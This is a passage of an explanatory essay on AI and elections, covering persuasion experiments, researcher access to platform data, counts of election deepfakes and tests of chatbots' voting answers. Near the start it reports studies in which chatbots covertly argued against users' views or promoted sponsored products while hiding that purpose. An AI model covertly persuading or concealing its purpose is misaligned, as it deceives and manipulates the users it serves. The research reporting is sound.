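All these experiments showed people persuasive material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people's use of a chatbot over eight weeks. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

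Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The most likely reason is that people heard fewer arguments from the covert chatbot, which had to wait for the subject to come up, than in the open conversation, which was entirely about it. If the number of claims drives persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, occasional remarks should have little effect. A chatbot may also argue less persuasively when it has to hide its purpose. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told a model to promote sponsored products while concealing that it was promoting them. About 41% of shoppers chose a sponsored product, nearly 15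 percentage points fewer than with an openly persuasive version.

Openness itself probably doesn't persuade people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation. This reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested. The open conversation in the eight-week experiment therefore probably persuaded people despite its openness. That experiment changed the secrecy and the amount of argument together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

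Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world. The 2024 experts underestimated how well AI can persuade people who are listening, but their doubts about whether it could reach voters have held up better. Campaigns are now testing those doubts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some used AI texting in the 2026 midterms to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. Unlike the mass texts of 2020, these systems can hold a conversation, but only with voters who reply.

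## Counts of AI fakes, and the platform data researchers lack

Platforms hold most of the data that would show whether an AI fake reached voters. Rose Jackson chaired a discussion of this problem at the Future of Speech Online conference on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. Her guests were Rebekah Tromble, who directs an institute on data and politics at George Washington University; Brandon Silverman, who founded CrowdTangle, a tool for following what spreads on social media; and Agustina Del Campo, a university professor in Argentina who works on technology and human rights. The transcript in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Future of Speech Online* (2024) is made up of rough live captions, so it is more reliable for the speakers' meaning than for their exact words.

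Jackson said data access matters because people need evidence about platforms before they can decide which questions to ask and which policies to pursue. She described the European Union's Digital Services Act as a "world changing experiment" that many countries were watching. She asked who should get data under the law, what kind of data they should get, and how to decide which researchers to trust with sensitive information.

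She also gave an example of why the answers matter outside Europe. The law made companies report which official EU languages their content moderators could read, and as she remembered it, the first reports came out when the war in Gaza started. She thought X had also listed Arabic and Hebrew, which aren't official EU languages but had suddenly become relevant.

Jackson recalled the debate over whether AI would fundamentally change the year's elections, and asked what researchers had learned from those already held. She didn't offer her own answer, and none of her guests addressed the part about AI. Silverman and Tromble described political attacks on researchers, and Del Campo described governments that had given officials new powers during elections without disclosing what they asked platforms to do.

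Jackson was most certain about the lawsuits, subpoenas and online campaigns against researchers, which she called "very intentional and coordinated attacks". She said the DFRLab had faced some of the same pressure, and that its researchers abroad joked that the Americans now knew what it was like. She had a stake in this because her own lab depended on such research.

### How researchers lost access

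Tromble said that ten years earlier, some platforms had fairly open application programming interfaces (APIs), which let researchers' software request data in bulk. Silverman agreed that researchers could see more then, but said the period was probably terrible for ethics and privacy. Platforms have since closed or restricted many of these channels. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) reports that X announced the end of free access to its API in 2023 and that Meta shut down its CrowdTangle tool in 2024. According to the conference organisers' description of the panel, *Post-Mortems* (2024), some companies were also cutting the staff and projects that supported research.

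The DFRLab's tracker of foreign interference in the 2020 election had a score based on engagement with posts on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. The lab couldn't reproduce that score for 2024 because it lacked the platform data. When Linzer and colleagues examined the new tracker, it listed generative AI as a method in 39 of 90 incidents. That count gives some indication of how often foreign operations used AI, but little indication of how many Americans paid attention.

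In any count of fakes, a deepfake seen by 300 people adds as much to the total as one seen by 3 million. To estimate their effects, a researcher would need to know who saw each one, whether the platform's recommendation system promoted it, and what those people did afterwards.

Some information is public but hard to use. Meta and Google label certain political advertisements as digitally created, but when a New York University team exported the data to search it, the labels were missing. Research assistants had to look through the advertisements one by one for a small grey line of text. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, propose adding a yes-or-no field to the data to show whether an advertiser used AI.

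### Europe's rules on researcher access

The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. Under Article 40(12), they can apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts and their view counts. For private data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the platform to provide it.

Only the first route was operating when Jackson's panel met. Tromble said almost every platform covered by the law had at least posted a notice on its website inviting applications, but many had done little more. The companies were deciding for themselves who counted as a researcher and which projects to approve. The second route was on hold until the European Commission issued detailed rules.

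The Commission adopted those rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. In October it also announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service barred even eligible researchers from scraping, or automatically collecting, public posts from its pages.

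Tromble had warned that the system would be bumpy for at least its first year to 18 months. Counting from October 2025, it might begin to work well between late 2026 and spring 2027, too late to monitor the American midterms as they happened. The law also limits these requests to research on risks within the European Union, so a study of American voters would need a European connection.

Del Campo's more basic objection was that the law focuses on risks that arise on platforms, while in many countries the main threat to human rights is the state. The law also offers little help with offline deception, such as the fake ballots that people in Argentina have found under their doors. Silverman raised the practical concern that an election monitoring group can't do much with 150 petabytes of data unless somebody pays for tools to analyse it.

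Silverman was optimistic that new laws would start to improve access in the United States by 2026. Six months later, Brennen and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to pass any comprehensive technology law for several years, and suggested that states should require public archives of digital political ads.

### Three counts for 2024

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment, is the widest of the three best-known counts. It recorded 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, with at least one in four-fifths of those countries. Candidates and parties were behind a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors behind a fifth, while 46% had no known source.

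The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) counted 215 incidents in the 2024 national elections. It included every reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting, so CIVICUS is mistaken in calling them all deepfake disinformation. According to the accounts the panel collected, 69% of the incidents were harmful. In *IPIE Report Shows Widespread Use of GenAI Incidents in 2024 National Elections* (2025), the panel explains that it worked from media reports and that the effect on any particular election remains hard to measure.

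Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined the 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 showed no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters so that the government could not identify and punish them. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception. WIRED had also listed one video as AI-made when its maker had hired an actor.

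The New York University team found 71 examples for its archive of AI in American political communication. It had hoped campaign consultants would submit their own work, but very few did, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. The German Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Democracy Initiative* had the same difficulty in a study of six countries, including the United States, because campaigns often have no incentive to reveal that they used AI.

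The 69% and the 50% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The International Panel recorded whether an incident was described as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan judged what its maker intended. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date does harm without anyone intending to deceive, so it could be counted as harmful by the first measure and not deceptive by the second.

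Other trackers use still broader definitions. A Purdue University database held just under 500 items going back to 2017, according to Brennen and colleagues. It includes ordinary users' posts, images altered without AI and genuine material that somebody called fake. A tracker from the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had more than 46,500 entries, but these were news articles about AI and the election.

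A count built from news reports probably misses many uses of AI and exaggerates the share that were harmful, because reporters look for alarming cases and ignore most dull ones. When the New York University researchers searched for themselves, the additional examples they found were mostly harmless, while the press had already covered most of the harmful ones. Such a count will also miss fakes that nobody recognised, since detection software is unreliable, and those that circulated only in private messages.

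Studies that start from a defined body of material are more informative, because they give a proportion. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of two million WhatsApp messages in India, in which fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral contained AI-made content. In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation recorded by the News Literacy Project, an education group, involved AI. Meta said AI was involved in less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections. Meta produced that figure itself, and fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, but AI's share was small in all three cases.

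### Whether a low count means a small effect

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI changed little because deception was already cheap. They estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Donald Trump, for example, shared AI-made pictures of Taylor Swift fans in T-shirts supporting him. His campaign could have got similar pictures by handing out shirts at a rally. Two of the images he shared were real photographs of a supporter.

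At a few hundred dollars per picture, ten thousand fakes would be expensive, so this argument applies better to single fakes than to mass production. On mass production, they argue that supply doesn't limit misinformation. They say people look for claims that fit what they already believe, and extra fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans.

In *Don't Panic Yet* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay interpret these findings in light of decades of research on voting. Party loyalty often forms early in life and influences what people later accept. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election,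 they detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates. An anonymous deepfake is unlikely to sway many voters if campaigns that spend billions of dollars barely do.

Most of this evidence concerns one-way messages, not conversations with AI. Simon and Altay expect people to be as cautious about a chatbot's claims as they are about other sources. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 cast some doubt on that, at least for people who agree to talk with a chatbot.

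*Generative Propaganda* offers another reason why so little of the AI content was deceptive. Influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden attacks could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If that is right, these risks would not deter anonymous forgers, and nearly half of the International Panel's incidents had no known source.

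Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions for 2024 failed, but they think it just as hasty to declare that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", as the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay does. They think nobody can say how much AI mattered, because there are so few examples and so little data from platforms.

Simon and Altay also want much better data, but they argue that a catastrophe would have been visible without it. If AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there should have been unexplained gaps between polls and results, or odd patterns of turnout. This is a good argument against a large effect, but it can't exclude a shift of half a point in a close race, which would fall within the ordinary error of polls. They accept that the evidence doesn't rule out subtler influence.

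The slow loss of trust that worried the DFRLab's experts is even harder to find in a list of incidents. Michael Zelenko, who worked on the news site Rest of World's tracker, told Linzer and colleagues that no single item had been decisive, but that AI had made the information space "louder and noisier and trashier". No tracker will record a voter who gives up looking for reliable news because of that noise, and most won't record a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a fake. Measuring either would take repeated surveys of the same people, combined with records of what they saw online.

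Linzer also points out that Trump's quick win in 2024 spared the United States one of the riskiest situations, a long, disputed count during which forged evidence of fraud might have reached a large, angry audience.

### Deepfakes and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Deepfakes were part of ordinary campaigning well before the midterm vote. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation, published an AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In it he appears to say on camera what he had actually told a reporter off camera about a government shutdown. The video carried a small AI label. Trackers might disagree about whether to call it deceptive, because the footage is fake but the quotation is real and the label discloses the use of AI.

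By April 2026, most state laws on deepfakes required only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted platforms to renew their 2024 election commitments.

Comparing the number of reported deepfakes in 2024 and 2026 could be misleading. Kevin Paeth of the AI Incident Database warned that some harms would become less newsworthy as the tools spread, even if they remained just as serious. A tracker that relies on news reports could therefore record fewer fakes even if voters saw more of them.

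Chatbots' answers to voters are easier to study, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and check the reply. The Center for Democracy and Technology tested five chatbots on 18 July 2024, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its report, *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024), describes 77 prompts about voting with a disability, most of them state-specific. Over a third of the answers contained incorrect information, and 61% had some fault, such as an error, important omission or evasion. These figures exclude prompts that imitated people trying to misuse the chatbots.

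Some of the errors were trivial, such as broken links, but reviewers judged that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent someone from voting. The chatbot Mixtral wrongly described electronic ballot return as available to voters in Alabama and unavailable in Colorado, where some voters with disabilities could use it. Mixtral, Llama and Claude all wrongly ruled it out in North Carolina too. Mixtral also recommended an organisation that didn't exist. The rules on accessible voting are unusually complicated and vary by state, so these error rates may be higher than for simpler questions.

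The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran a larger test in June 2026, with six newer models and questions about ten states. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found that 71% of answers to ordinary voting questions in English were accurate and complete. About 12% were wrong or out of date, and the rest mostly left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

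Every model gave worse answers in Spanish. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were wrong or out of date. The chatbots did better on leading questions based on false claims, such as rumours about voting machines. In English, no model endorsed more than 4% of these claims.

The two tests don't show whether chatbots improved between 2024 and 2026, because the questions and scoring were different and the later models could search the web. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, asked each question only once, and reached most of the models through developer interfaces instead of the apps voters use. Researchers can repeat such tests with better samples, but they would need the companies' records to learn how many voters asked these questions and what answers they received.
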